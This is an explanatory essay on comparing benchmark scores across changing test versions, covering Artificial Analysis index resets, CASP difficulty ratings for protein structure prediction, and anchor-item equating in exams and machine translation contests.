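Every drop in the table came with a change of version, and the leading model stayed the same through the January and June changes. Aigazine reported that GPT-5.2 scored 73 on version 3.0, and The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* reported a score of 50 on version 4.0, which replaced three tests, including LiveCodeBench, with harder ones. In June, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 64.9, and a week later the same model scored 60 on version 4.1.

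Between December 2025 and July 2026, the top score fell by 12 points, from 73 to 61, even though better models raised it within versions. The two version changes lowered it by 23 and 5 points, a total of 28. New models raised it by 15 points on version 4.0 and 1 point on version 4.1, a total of 16. The 16-point total does not measure progress, because a point on one version is not equivalent to a point on another.

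The scores of individual models also change between versions of the index. Claude Opus 5 scored 61 at its launch in July but has 44 on version 5.0.1, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*. Its successor, Opus 5.5, scored 58 on version 5.0 in October. That is about 14 points above Opus 5 on a nearly identical version, but 3 points below Opus 5's launch score. GPT-5's score had already fallen from 68 to an estimated 23 before version 5 came out, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do GPT-5 (High)*.

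The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, and its results support the same conclusion. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5*, the model ranked first of 136 at release but later ranked 71st of 242, when its score was 150 and the best score was 173.

The version changes affected some models more than others. Claude Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 by about five points on both version 4.0 and version 4.1, so the change in difficulty barely affected the gap between them. But Gemini 3 Pro went from three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 on version 3.0 to one point behind it on version 4.0. With version 5.0, the gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) grew from 3 points to 12 by the company's count. The company counted Kimi K3.1 Pro as open-weight, although its developer had not yet released it for download. The best models that people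 could already download were 26 points behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed by the most on two newly added tests, one of scientific research tasks and one of difficult academic questions. Much of the growth from 3 points to 12 came from the choice of tests, so it does not show that open-weight developers suddenly fell behind.

Artificial Analysis also changed the scoring. In version 4.1.1, released in August 2026, it replaced the AI models that grade answers on three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point and the largest increase was 2.7 points, but Claude Opus 5 rose from 61 to 63, twice the gain that had put it ahead of Claude Fable 5 in July.

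Artificial Analysis has given its reasons for these resets. It dropped an instruction-following test in June because frontier models all scored too similarly on it, and a science test in September because models had mastered it. It also said, when announcing the September version, that it wanted more realistic tasks and more private test sets to make gaming harder. Private material made up 20% of the weighting in version 4.1, 40% in the September version, and 60% in version 5.0. The company had held back changes during several major model launches to keep the index stable, but decided that models were improving too quickly to keep waiting.

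When a new version comes out, Artificial Analysis recalculates the scores on its website, but its old articles keep the old figures. The chart of progress over time on its *AIトレンド* page uses a single version for every model. Problems arise mainly when someone compares headline figures from different dates. The company's own wording can also mislead, as on 1 September, when it called Claude Fable 5.1's 66 "the highest score we have measured", although two models had reached 73 on version 3.0. With version 5.0 it introduced a separate Progress Index, meant to track models over time on one continuous scale.

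## Protein structure prediction: rating the difficulty of each target

To compare rounds, CASP's organisers rate each protein's difficulty using facts about the protein rather than the entrants' scores. If they relied on the scores, they couldn't tell whether low scores in a given year came from harder proteins or worse methods.

The difficulty ratings are based on how people predicted structures for most of CASP's history. Proteins with similar sequences usually fold into similar shapes, so a modeller would search the Protein Data Bank for a relative of the target, copy its shape and adjust the copy. A known structure used this way is called a *template*. The task was fairly easy with a close template and very hard without one.

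### From the laboratory to the score sheet

Laboratories offer CASP their unpublished structures through a form on its website or by marking an unreleased entry in the Protein Data Bank as a target. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, report that 52 structures arrived in time for the 2020 round. The organisers split the complexes into their chains, which gave 68 targets for single-protein prediction, then divided these into 96 evaluation units for scoring.

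Most units are *domains*, parts of a protein that fold more or less independently. An entrant may predict two domains almost perfectly but get the angle between them wrong. If assessors scored the whole protein, one domain would fit the measured structure and the other would not, but when they score the domains separately, both do well.

The assessors decide where to split a target by looking at how entrants performed on the separate and combined domains, so the entrants' results influence what counts as an item. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that units have grown as methods improved, because assessors now keep domains together if most groups can predict how they fit. Larger units tend to get lower scores, so the average score does not show all the progress since the early rounds.

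The organisers sorted the 2020 units into four classes, from proteins with an obvious template to those with no detectable relative of known structure. Predicting a structure in the hardest class is called template-free modelling.

### How GDT_TS works

The main score for a single protein is GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. A program lays the model over the measured structure in many ways and calculates how far each amino acid is from its correct position. It represents each amino acid by one atom, the alpha carbon in the protein's backbone. Distances are in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and neighbouring alpha carbons are about 3.8 Å apart.

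The program uses four distance limits: 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å. For each limit it finds the placement that brings the most amino acids within that distance, and it may choose a different placement each time. GDT_TS is the average of the four percentages:

GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) ÷ 4

If a model has 50% of its amino acids within 1 Å, 70% within 2 Å, 90% within 4 Å and 98% within 8 Å, its score is 77.

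The four limits make the score useful for both rough and accurate models. Almost every amino acid in a good model is within 8 Å of its correct position, so only the tight limits separate good models from each other. Few amino acids in a rough model are within 2 Å, so the differences between rough models' scores come mostly from the wide limits.

Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, give rules of thumb for reading the scores, and the report on the 2020 round adds a threshold for agreement with experiment:

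| GDT_TS | What it usually means |
|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | No better than a random model |
| Above 50 | The overall fold is right |
| Above 75 | Many details are right at the level of atoms |
| Above 90 | About as accurate as an experiment |

A score of 100 is very unlikely even for a perfect method, because the measured structure has errors of its own.

### A difficulty scale in two parts

Venclovas, Zemla and colleagues (2003), in *Assessment of Progress Over the CASP Experiments*, used the following method to compare the first five rounds, from 1994 to 2002:

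1. Compare the target's measured structure with every structure that was public at the time, and choose the most similar one as the template. The measure of similarity is how many alpha carbons come within 5 Å of a partner when one structure lies over the other.
2. Among the matched amino acids, calculate the percentage that are identical in the two proteins. This is the sequence identity.
3. Rank the targets on both measures, and average each target's two ranks to get its difficulty.
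4. Plot the GDT_TS of the best model of each target against difficulty, smooth the results by averaging five neighbouring targets at a time, and compare the curves for different rounds.

Both measures matter because entrants see only the sequence. A target may closely resemble a known structure, but if the sequences have little in common, entrants may not find that structure or may align the target's sequence with the wrong parts of it.

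Averaging the ranks loses some information. Suppose the two easiest targets in a set overlap with their templates by 95% and 85%, and have sequence identities of 30% and 50%. The first target ranks first for structure and second for sequence, and the second target has the opposite ranks. Both get a difficulty of 1.5, although the first has a better template and the second has one that is easier to find. Venclovas and colleagues accepted this loss for the convenience of a single scale.

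To see how the field as a whole was doing, they averaged the scores of the best six models of each target, all from different groups. They did not average over all entrants because many were not professionals in the field or were just trying out an idea.

### Early gains and a long slow period

From 1994 to 1996 the best models improved clearly over most of the difficulty range. The curves for 1996, 1998 and 2000 were hard to tell apart. In 2002 the scores rose modestly for targets of medium difficulty, with no clear gain for the easiest or hardest. The averages of six models showed the 2002 gain more strongly, and also showed a gain from 1996 to 1998 for targets of medium difficulty.

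Venclovas and colleagues partly explained the lack of progress on easy targets. They calculated how much of each target a modeller would get right by copying the best template without mistakes, and found no target on which an entrant had clearly beaten this limit. Where the target and template had more than 30% of their sequence in common, most models had already reached the limit. To do better, entrants needed a way to improve on the template, and nobody had an effective one.

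The scale did not work for proteins with entirely new folds, which have no template, because its two measures are of little use without one. Other features affect the difficulty of these proteins, including size and whether the chain forms mostly helices, which entrants had tended to predict better. Venclovas and colleagues compared models of these proteins without a difficulty score and saw that steady improvement had paused.

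Progress remained slow for years afterwards. According to CASP's own history, the accuracy of template-based models improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the previous ten years.

In template-free modelling, it was hard even to tell whether progress had stopped, because there were so few suitable targets. As more structures became public, fewer new proteins lacked a template. *Automatic Prediction of Protein 3D Structures by Probabilistic Multi-template Homology Modeling* counts 26 template-free targets in 2010 and only 15 in 2012. If scores on such targets have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the two years' averages has a standard error of about 5 points, so a real gain of several points could easily go unnoticed.

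The remaining targets may also have been of a different kind. When the organisers compared the 2012 round with earlier ones, they found no recent improvement in template-free modelling, but they acknowledged that a change in the targets might explain this.

### The jumps of 2018 and 2020

In 2018 the average score of the best template-free models rose from 52.9 to 65.7. The trend line for all targets had previously dropped steeply as difficulty increased, but that year it stayed above 60 even for the hardest proteins.

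Kryshtafovych and colleagues checked whether easier targets could explain the rise. The average difficulty of template-free targets had barely changed over three rounds. The 2016 and 2018 targets also had nearly the same average similarity to known structures, and nearly the same spread.

A separate measurement also showed what had improved. Entrants had long tried to predict *contacts*, pairs of amino acids that end up close together in the folded protein, by looking for positions that tend to change together across related proteins. For years only about 20% of the predicted contacts were real. The best method reached 27% in 2014, 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018, when several groups used deep neural networks. The networks could also predict a range of distances between amino acids, which helped entrants build better models. The most accurate models overall came from DeepMind (now Google DeepMind).

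The jump in 2020 was even larger. DeepMind's AlphaFold2 brought the trend line to about 95 for the easiest targets and 85 for the hardest. About two thirds of the 96 units had a best score above 90. Even among units with no detectable template, about 30% passed 90 and 75% reached at least 80.

A change in difficulty could hardly account for the rise in scores on the hardest targets, from a little over 60 to about 85 in two years. The trend lines of earlier rounds reached only about 90 even for the easiest targets. Without better methods, scores could have risen this much only if the proteins with no known relatives had been almost as easy for the old programs as proteins with a close template.

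The results within the round supported the same conclusion. Other groups beat AlphaFold2 on only four targets, and easy targets could not explain its lead. The other groups had also improved. Automatic servers, which did not include AlphaFold2, performed about as well in 2020 as the best of all groups had in 2018.

The adjustment for difficulty mattered much more in years when progress was slow. An error of three points in the estimated difficulty hardly affects a measured gain of 25 points, but it can hide a real gain of two points or make one appear where there was none.

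### What the method takes for granted

Comparing rounds at equal difficulty assumes that targets with the same rating are equally hard in any year, but entrants' resources change. Venclovas and colleagues chose each template from the structures that were public when the target was open, which is the fair choice. Even so, a later entrant may have many more templates to combine and far more related sequences to study. The gain at equal difficulty therefore reflects larger databases as well as better programs. This is fine for a biologist who wants to know how good a model to expect, but it overstates how much the programs themselves improved.

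Once programs predicted contacts, a target's difficulty depended heavily on how many related sequences were known, which the two-part scale did not include. In 2018, every template-free target with plenty of related sequences got a model with the right overall fold. New sequence data from environmental samples more than doubled the number of related sequences for two targets that had previously had barely enough, but Kryshtafovych and colleagues judged the overall effect of such data to be modest so far.

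The supply of targets was changing at the same time. Cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen molecules and can handle large assemblies, produced seven of the 52 structures in 2020 and 49 of the 101 targets in 2024. Because the contest uses whatever structures laboratories are working on, its targets change with the laboratories' equipment and interests.

In earlier rounds, a target's position on the scale was a good guide to its score. AlphaFold2 removed most of that relation. In 2020 the trend line fell by only about 10 points from one end of the scale to the other, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that the four classes were "no longer very relevant". Correcting for targets' positions on the scale does almost nothing if those at opposite ends get almost the same score.

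Even the remaining 10 points may not reflect how hard the proteins were to predict. Targets without known relatives tended to have poorer experimental data, so some of the disagreement could come from errors in the measured structures. On one target, the best computed structures fitted the laboratory's raw data better than the laboratory's own structure did. Some other differences arose because entrants lacked information. For example, the shape of one protein in a bacterium's whip-like tail depends heavily on its neighbours in the assembly, but entrants had modelled it alone.

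### Using an unchanged program in 2024

By the 2024 round, the availability of templates had no significant correlation with the quality of models, and no obvious new scale of difficulty has replaced the old one. Protein size seems to matter most. In their overview of that round, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that 18 of the 21 units for which no entrant reached 90 came from proteins of at least 500 amino acids. They found that the number of related sequences had only a minor effect, but very few targets had a small number. Yuan and colleagues, however, assessed the same round and found that accuracy rose with the number of related sequences.

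Yuan and colleagues instead used a program to measure difficulty. ColabFold, a public server that runs AlphaFold2, had made predictions in both the 2022 and 2024 rounds. If it did better on the 2024 targets, they were probably easier. The assessors compared its results using GDT_HA, a stricter version of GDT_TS.

| Average GDT_HA | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring group | 71.6 | 77.4 | +5.8 |
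| ColabFold | 64.7 | 72.2 | +7.5 |

The second row suggests that the targets had become easier. Without ColabFold's scores, the first row would look like solid progress. The smaller gap does not show that the leading groups had got worse, because easy targets leave less room to beat ColabFold.

The assessors therefore paired each of the 59 suitable units from 2024 with a 2022 unit on which ColabFold had scored about the same. ColabFold averaged 72.06 on the 2022 units and 72.23 on the 2024 units. The best models from any group averaged 80.80 in 2022 and 81.01 in 2024, so the gain had shrunk to 0.2 points, well within the range of chance.

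They also drew random samples from the 2022 units, weighted to give roughly the same spread of ColabFold scores as in 2024. In about a third of the samples of similar difficulty, the 2022 entrants did better than the 2024 entrants.

ColabFold itself changed somewhat between the rounds, however, because its operators updated its databases and moved to a newer version of AlphaFold2's trained parameters. If these updates raised its scores, the 2024 targets were harder than they appeared, and the matching hid some progress. The comparison also leaves out 15 units from complexes of protein with RNA or DNA, which ColabFold could not model. The number and share of groups that beat ColabFold did grow between the rounds. Yuan and colleagues think this may be due to AlphaFold3, which came out as a web server at the start of the 2024 round.

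### Different kinds of plateau

Predictions of single proteins no longer need to improve much. For every evaluation unit in 2024, at least one group predicted the correct fold. The median of the best scores had already passed 90 in 2020, then rose slightly in 2022 and hardly at all in 2024. Kryshtafovych and colleagues attribute this plateau to the limits of experimental accuracy, so it is weak evidence about whether the programs are still improving. There were fewer poor models than before, but this improvement barely affects the median.

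For RNA, a plateau means the methods still fail. CASP added RNA structures in 2022, and in 2024 almost all predictions were poor unless a related structure was available. Deep learning did no better than older approaches. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect the main reason is a shortage of known RNA structures to train on.

Protein complexes are somewhere in between. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, report that in 2022 entrants produced at least one successful model for 37 of 41 complexes (90%), compared with 31% in 2020. They describe the improvement in 2024 as moderate, and some of it may come from the slightly easier targets mentioned earlier. The leading groups predicted only a little over half of the complexes to high accuracy.

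Antibodies bound to their antigens are especially hard to predict, because the two proteins have not evolved together and their sequences hold few clues to how they fit. One group still succeeded on more than 60% of these complexes in 2024, mainly with an older method that tries many ways of fitting the two proteins together. There were only eight such complexes, so a success rate near 60% has a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues did not think the result was enough to establish a breakthrough.

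### Harder targets for 2026

For the 2026 round, CASP made complexes with antibodies and other immune molecules a separate category. It also asked for predictions of RNA and DNA, proteins bound to small drug-like molecules, molecules that take several shapes, and unusually difficult proteins. By one count during the season, CASP had released 31 protein targets and 35 RNA targets, although the 2020 contest had not included RNA.

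An average over all the 2026 targets would cover a different mixture of molecules from any earlier average. Scores for single proteins alone are also hard to compare, because the organisers prefer proteins that AlphaFold3 models badly. AlphaFold3's low scores in 2026 would partly reflect this selection, so using it to measure the change in difficulty since 2024 would give a biased answer. A different program that took part in both rounds would be better, provided that it does not fail on the same proteins.

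CASP has also changed its rules and now posts complexes in two stages, as it did with the astrovirus spike. Only the second stage, in which entrants know the number of copies of each chain, resembles earlier rounds. When CASP tried a similar arrangement in 2024, the extra information improved the average scores of more than 60% of the 28 leading groups that the assessors studied. First-stage scores should therefore be lower than scores from older rounds, even if the complexes are equally hard.

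CASP presented the 2026 results at its conference in Rome. Mao and Yang reported first places for the team from Nankai and Tianjin, including in single-protein prediction, both on the overall score and on the accuracy of the whole structure. The team also came first for immune complexes, for complexes overall and for predicting the number of copies of each chain. Its system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs in parallel and selects from the structures they produce. We cannot tell from these placings whether the field has moved beyond its 2024 plateau.

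### Who pays for new targets

A contest that replaces all its items also has to pay for new ones every time. CASP doesn't pay for the most expensive part, determining the structures, because laboratories do that for their own research. It still has to find the targets, keep them secret, process tens of thousands of models and support the assessors. The organisers collected about 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds, and they expected CASP's narrower focus in 2026 to make suitable targets harder to find.

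The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) supported this work for years. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists an award of $638,990 for fiscal year 2024 and a grant period ending 31 May 2025. If the previous year's award was similar, the 2024 round cost NIH about $1.3 million, or roughly $13,000 for each of its 101 targets. Science and STAT reported in July 2025 that the funding had lapsed and that Google DeepMind had made a gift to the contest.

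Google DeepMind has an interest in CASP. The contest made AlphaFold2's success credible, most leading entrants build on AlphaFold, and the organisers use AlphaFold3 to judge which targets are hard enough. John Jumper of Google DeepMind, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold2, is on CASP's scientific advisory board.

CASP has strong protections against favouritism in the scoring. Assessors may not compete in the categories they judge, they do not know whose models they are scoring, and CASP publishes the models and results for others to check. Google DeepMind also did not enter the 2024 round; a researcher outside the company submitted models from the AlphaFold3 server. A donor could more easily influence the choice of categories, which is a matter of judgment and affects who looks good. There is no evidence that Google DeepMind has done so.

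Dependence on a company also makes the contest vulnerable to changes in that company's plans. Scientific American has since reported that Google DeepMind's AlphaFold team has broken up. A fixed test can survive a year without funding, but CASP needs new structures, and staff to handle them, every two years.

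## Keeping some items secret and using them again: translation contests and school exams

CASP's old targets become public, so its organisers cannot set them again and have to judge difficulty in other ways. Examination boards have a more direct method, which is to keep some questions secret after an exam and use them again in a later one. *Anchor items* are items that organisers repeat in two or more rounds to compare the scores. If this year's candidates do better than last year's on identical questions, easier questions cannot explain the improvement.

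### How an exam board uses a common block

The SAT is an American university admissions test run by the non-profit College Board. Students sit different versions of it, called forms, and universities compare their scores. Kolen begins *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* with a student who takes such a test twice and scores higher the second time, perhaps only because the second form was easier.

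For many years the paper SAT had an extra section that did not count towards the score. Some students answered questions in it that students at an earlier sitting had also answered, so the board could compare the two groups on the same questions.

The fifth edition of the handbook *Educational Measurement* lists this arrangement as "nonequivalent groups with anchor test". One group takes the old form, another takes the new form, and both take the same anchors. The board does not assume that the groups are equally able. A board can do without anchors if it randomly gives each person in one large group one of the two forms. A contest can't do this across years, because next year's systems do not exist yet.

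Suppose entrants in year one average 50% on the anchors and 55% on the rest of the form. In year two they average 65% on the same anchors and 60% on a new form. If a point on the anchors is worth the same as a point on the form, the correction takes three steps:

1. The anchors are the same, so the rise from 50% to 65% is a gain in ability of 15 points.
2. On a form as hard as the old one, the year-two entrants would have gained 15 points as well and scored 70%.
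3. They scored 60%, so the new form is 10 points harder.

The raw score rose by only 5 points instead of 15 because the new form was 10 points harder. The board can now also convert the score of someone who never saw the anchors. A score of 60% on the new form is equivalent to about 70% on the old one.

Now suppose the anchors have leaked, which raises the year-two average on them by 5 points to 70%. The gain appears to be 20 points, so the board expects an average of 75% on the new form. Entrants still average 60%, so the form looks 15 points harder instead of 10. The board then adds 5 points too many to everyone's score, including people who never saw a leaked question. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) warn in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that one error in the conversion can affect every examinee.

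People who retake an exam can cause a similar error without cheating. A study of a licensing exam, summarised in *SLE related Publications 2010 2022* (2026), a list from the US National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), found that repeat takers and first-time takers gave almost the same conversion between forms. But averaging over all repeaters hid a problem, because the conversions differed substantially depending on which form the repeaters had taken before. Some had already taken the form to which the board was linking the new one, so they had probably seen the anchors.

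College Board also tries out questions in advance. When it moved the SAT from paper to computers, it pretested the new questions to check that they were about as hard as the old ones, according to its *Digital SAT Faculty Guide*. Pretesting avoids repeating a scored question, but it still requires showing the question to someone before the exam.

### What the correction assumes

In the example, a point on the anchors counted the same as a point on the form. This fails if scores on one have less room to improve. Suppose entrants start at 50% on the anchors and 90% on the form. A real improvement might add 15 points to the anchor score and 5 to the form score, even if the new form is exactly as hard as the old one. The calculation would then wrongly show the new form to be 10 points harder.

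Exam boards have several ways to deal with unequal scales. Kolen's module covers three:

- The *mean* method adds the same number of points to every score, as in the example.
- The *linear* method also adjusts for how widely the scores spread. Suppose a group would average 60 on the new form with a standard deviation of 10, and 70 on the old form with a standard deviation of 12. Someone with 70 on the new form is one standard deviation above average, which is 82 on the old form. The mean method would give 80.
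- The *equipercentile* method matches scores that the same percentage of the group would reach.

*The biggest equating study in the world ever*, a report from the exam organisation Cambridge, compares 69 equating techniques on data from 1,000 real exams, each split into two artificial forms that share anchor items. It notes that specialists still disagree about which work best under which conditions.

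No technique can correct for anchors that cover only part of the subject. Suppose a test is half arithmetic and half geometry, but all the anchors are arithmetic. If entrants improve by 20 points in arithmetic and not at all in geometry, they gain 10 points on the whole test. Their scores on the anchors rise by 20, so a new form that is just as hard as the old one appears 10 points harder. The anchors therefore need the same mix of topics and difficulty as the whole test.

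The anchors also have to stay the same in every way that affects the score, including wording, marking and working conditions. Entrants must not have seen them or learned their answers, which is hard to guarantee when the same entrants return each year.

### NIST's Progress test

NIST, which runs the TREC search contests, also ran a series of open evaluations of machine translation. In 2008 it introduced a secret set of texts to use again in later rounds. In its evaluation plan, NIST (2008) divided the Arabic and Chinese material into two sets of about 35,000 words per language. All participants in a language translated the Current set into English, and NIST gave them its human translations afterwards. Participants who accepted stricter rules also translated the Progress set, as follows:

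1. NIST emailed them the Arabic or Chinese texts without the human translations.
2. They ran their systems on the texts and sent back the output.
3. They deleted the texts, their translations and every file derived from them.
4. NIST scored the output and kept the set for the next round.

NIST encouraged only participants with a record of completing its evaluations to take the Progress test, and decided on newcomers case by case. The test texts dated from July 2007, so NIST prohibited training on material from that month. For the last round, NIST (2012) repeated this rule even for the news archives it otherwise approved for training, and prohibited participants from inspecting the test data before the evaluation period ended. NIST had to trust participants to follow these rules, because they ran the systems on their own computers.

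The main score was BLEU, which runs from 0 to 1. It measures how many of the words and short word sequences in a system's translation also appear in human translations of the same text. NIST had four professional translations of each text.

These are the scores of everyone who took the Progress test under the same training conditions in both 2008 and 2009, with their 2012 scores where they returned:

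| Language and participant | 2008 | 2009 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic: BBN Technologies | 0.4186 | 0.4379 | 0.4951 |
| Arabic: University of Southern California (USC) and Language Weaver | 0.4030 | 0.4296 | 0.4551 |
| Arabic: SRI International | 0.4011 | 0.4087 | – |
| Arabic: Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) | 0.2956 | 0.3303 | – |
| Arabic: AppTek, unrestricted training data | 0.4195 | 0.3955 | – |
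| Chinese: BBN Technologies | 0.3055 | 0.3153 | 0.3292 |
| Chinese: USC and Language Weaver | 0.2990 | 0.3225 | 0.3185 |
| Chinese: SRI International | 0.2617 | 0.2790 | – |
| Chinese: National Research Council Canada | 0.2480 | 0.2811 | 0.3372 |
| Chinese: University of Maryland | 0.2456 | 0.2500 | – |

Nine of the ten scores rose between 2008 and 2009. BBN, USC and SRI probably improved more than their scores indicate, because their 2008 entries combined several translation systems and their 2009 entries were single systems. The largest gain was by the University of Amsterdam, whose score on the Arabic test rose from 0.2824 in 2009, when it first took the test, to 0.4638 in 2012.

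NIST recalculated the 2008 scores in the table because it had changed how its BLEU script accounts for length. BLEU lowers the score of a translation that is too short, because a system could otherwise output only the few words it was sure of. The 2008 script compared the translation's length with that of the shortest of the four human versions, while the new script used the version closest in length (NIST, 2009).

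The change of script could easily have hidden a year's progress. For the 2008 Current set, NIST (2008) also published scores from a version of BLEU that already used the closest length. IBM's main Arabic system scored 0.4507 under the official rule and 0.4276 under the closest-length rule, a drop of 2.3 points on a scale of 100. BBN's score fell by 0.5 points and AppTek's by 0.1. IBM's drop was larger than the 1.9 points BBN gained on the Progress test from 2008 to 2009. NIST could correct for the new rule because it still had the old output.

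NIST designed the Progress test to show how much each participant had improved, and warned that problems processing older test sets might make comparisons between participants less meaningful. It did not say what the problems were, but participants may have set up their systems for the new texts and taken less care over the old ones.

### Was the 2009 test easier?

AppTek's score fell by 2.4 BLEU points (on a scale of 100) on the Progress test but rose by 3.1 points between the 2008 and 2009 Current sets. If the Progress texts serve as anchors, the difference between these two changes estimates how much easier the 2009 Current set was. The full results in NIST (2009) allow the same calculation for all five Arabic participants, but NIST did not publish this correction. All scores use the closest-length rule.

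| Participant | Change between the new sets | Change on the Progress set | How much easier the 2009 set looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBN | +3.88 | +1.93 | 1.95 |
| USC and Language Weaver | +5.33 | +2.66 | 2.67 |
| UPC | +7.12 | +3.47 | 3.65 |
| SRI | +4.95 | +0.76 | 4.19 |
| AppTek | +3.13 | −2.40 | 5.53 |

All five comparisons suggest that the 2009 set was easier, by 3.6 points on average. Without the anchors, the field would have appeared to improve by about 5 points, but the average gain on the Progress test was only 1.3.

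Part of the apparent drop in difficulty may instead be due to some teams' earlier access to the 2009 test data. NIST reported participants in GALE, a US government research programme, separately because they had had this access. BBN, USC, SRI and AppTek were in that group. Early access is unlikely to explain the whole shift, because UPC was not in the group and its figure is close to the average. BBN also entered its Progress run under a different name from its main run, so the two may not have come from the same system.

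The estimates range from 2 to 5.5 points, so applying one correction to every system would be risky. A text can be easier for one system than for another, and the five systems may not have handled the old texts equally well.

### The last round

The mixture of items had a large effect on the 2012 results. BBN's Chinese system rose from 0.3153 to 0.3292 overall, according to NIST's *Official Release of Results* (2012). It gained 3.9 points on news stories but lost 2.5 on web text. NIST would have measured a large improvement if it had used only news stories as anchors, and a decline if it had used only web text.

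NIST also tested, in effect, how rewording changes scores. It took English reference translations from the Progress sets and had people translate them back into Arabic twice, once in a style close to the English and once as if the text had originally been Arabic. The content and the correct answers were the same, but all twelve systems scored 1.4 to 2.3 points higher on the version closer to English. That is about as much as BBN gained on the Progress test between 2008 and 2009, so an organiser who rewords an anchor to disguise it can lose the ability to compare scores from year to year.

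After the 2012 round, NIST gave participants the Progress texts and translations, so they could no longer be used as a secret test. NIST (2013) then released them to other researchers through the Linguistic Data Consortium, an archive of language data. The Arabic set had 135 documents and the Chinese set had 122. For the next evaluation, NIST (2015) switched to text messages, chat and telephone conversations and planned no Progress set, so nothing linked the new scores to the old.

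### Two other translation contests

The International Workshop on Spoken Language Translation (IWSLT) used a similar method with TED talks. *Overview of the IWSLT 2012 Evaluation Campaign* (Federico, Cettolo and colleagues, 2012) reports that the organisers had never released the reference translations for the 2011 test, so they used it again in 2012 alongside a new one.

In the speech recognition task, the best 2011 system got 13.5% of the words wrong. The best 2012 system got 10.9% wrong on the same talks, an improvement of 2.6 points, and 12.1% wrong on the new 2012 talks. Comparing each year's best result on that year's talks would have shown an improvement of only 1.4 points, because the 2012 talks were harder. All seven systems made more errors on them.

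As at NIST, the organisers had to rescore old entries because they had corrected the reference transcripts since 2011. The recalculated error rates therefore differed from the published ones. The organisers also asked people to compare translations from both years side by side. For English to French, the two best text translation systems of 2012 beat the best of 2011.

The change in difficulty varied by language. The organisers ran baseline systems on the 2011 and 2012 sets. The German-to-English system's BLEU score, on a scale of 100, fell from 30.3 to 26.6, while the Brazilian Portuguese system's rose from 38.6 to 40.7. Anchors in one language would therefore have given the wrong correction for another.

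IWSLT's secrecy was weaker than NIST's because its reference translations came from volunteers who translate TED talks, and their work is public. The contest therefore depended on teams using only the permitted training data.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) replaces its whole test set every year. *20 Years of WMT* (Koehn, 2025) describes the new sets as created by hand, with no overlap with the training data. WMT also publishes much of its material afterwards. For example, its *Evaluation Task* (2009) offered the previous year's texts, human translations, system output and human judgments for download, so that researchers could develop better automatic scores.

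This openness makes WMT's old tests useful outside the contest. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, tested it on the 2014 sets. But the openness also leaves WMT with no built-in way to compare scores from different years, and researchers who want a fixed scale have to use old tests that any system could have been trained on.

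### How many anchors, and for how long

With few anchors, luck has a large effect on the estimated gain. Take two systems from neighbouring rounds, one of which gets an anchor right and the other wrong on 16% of the anchors, as in the earlier example of systems that took the same items. If their scores are close, the standard error of the gain is about 40 points divided by the square root of the number of anchors:

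- 25 anchors give a standard error of 8 points.
- 100 anchors give 4 points.
- 400 anchors give 2 points.
- 1,600 anchors give 1 point.

A contest needs four times as many anchor items to halve the standard error. It needs 256 anchor items for a gain of 5 points to be twice its standard error.

This formula assumes the anchors are independent. IWSLT's 2011 English-to-French set had 818 sentences from only eight talks, and a speaker with an unfamiliar accent can cause errors in every sentence of a talk. Such a set contains much less information than 818 unrelated sentences would.

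Using more anchors does not protect against leaks. Suppose anyone who has seen the anchors may leak some of them at any later time. Each round adds another group of entrants who have seen them, so more anchors may leak before each new round. If 1% of the anchors leak before the second round, 2% more before the third and 3% more before the fourth, entrants know 1%, 3% and 6% of them in those rounds. If the pattern continues, they know 15% by the sixth round, after five reuses.

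If knowing an anchor raises a system's chance of getting it right from 60% to 100%, the leaks add 0.4 points to the anchor score on the first reuse and 6 points on the fifth. With 1,600 anchors, that 6-point error is six times the standard error, so the score is wrong despite its apparent precision.

Using more anchors also gives leaks more influence over the ranking. In a round of 500 items, 100 anchors with this much leakage would add 1.2 points to the total score of an entrant who knew the leaked items, and 400 anchors would add 4.8 points. Organisers can avoid this by leaving the anchors out of the ranking, as College Board did with its unscored section and NIST with its separate set, but entrants then have to do extra work that does not count.

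### Replacing the anchors in batches

Organisers can limit exposure by using each anchor in only two rounds. Rounds one and two share batch A, rounds two and three share batch B, and so on. The organisers can publish each batch after its second use. IWSLT worked like this on a small scale. The 2011 set linked 2011 to 2012, and the organisers planned to hold back the 2012 set to link 2012 to 2013.

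However, comparing distant rounds requires several links, and each adds its own error. With 100 anchors per batch, one link has a standard error of 4 points. Five links in a row have a standard error of 4 × √5, or about 9 points.

Keeping the same anchors for all six rounds requires only one comparison, between the first round and the last. Systems that far apart disagree on more items, and if they disagree on 30% of the anchors, the standard error with 100 anchors is about 5.5 points. But leaks then add 6 points, whereas they add only 2 points in total across five links, at 0.4 points per link.

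The next table shows the typical error in the gain from round one to round six. This is the square root of the sum of the squared errors from chance and from leaks.

| Anchors in use for each comparison | Same anchors in all six rounds | New batch for each pair of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.5 points | 18.0 points |
| 100 | 8.1 points | 9.2 points |
| 400 | 6.6 points | 4.9 points |
| 1,600 | 6.2 points | 3.0 points |

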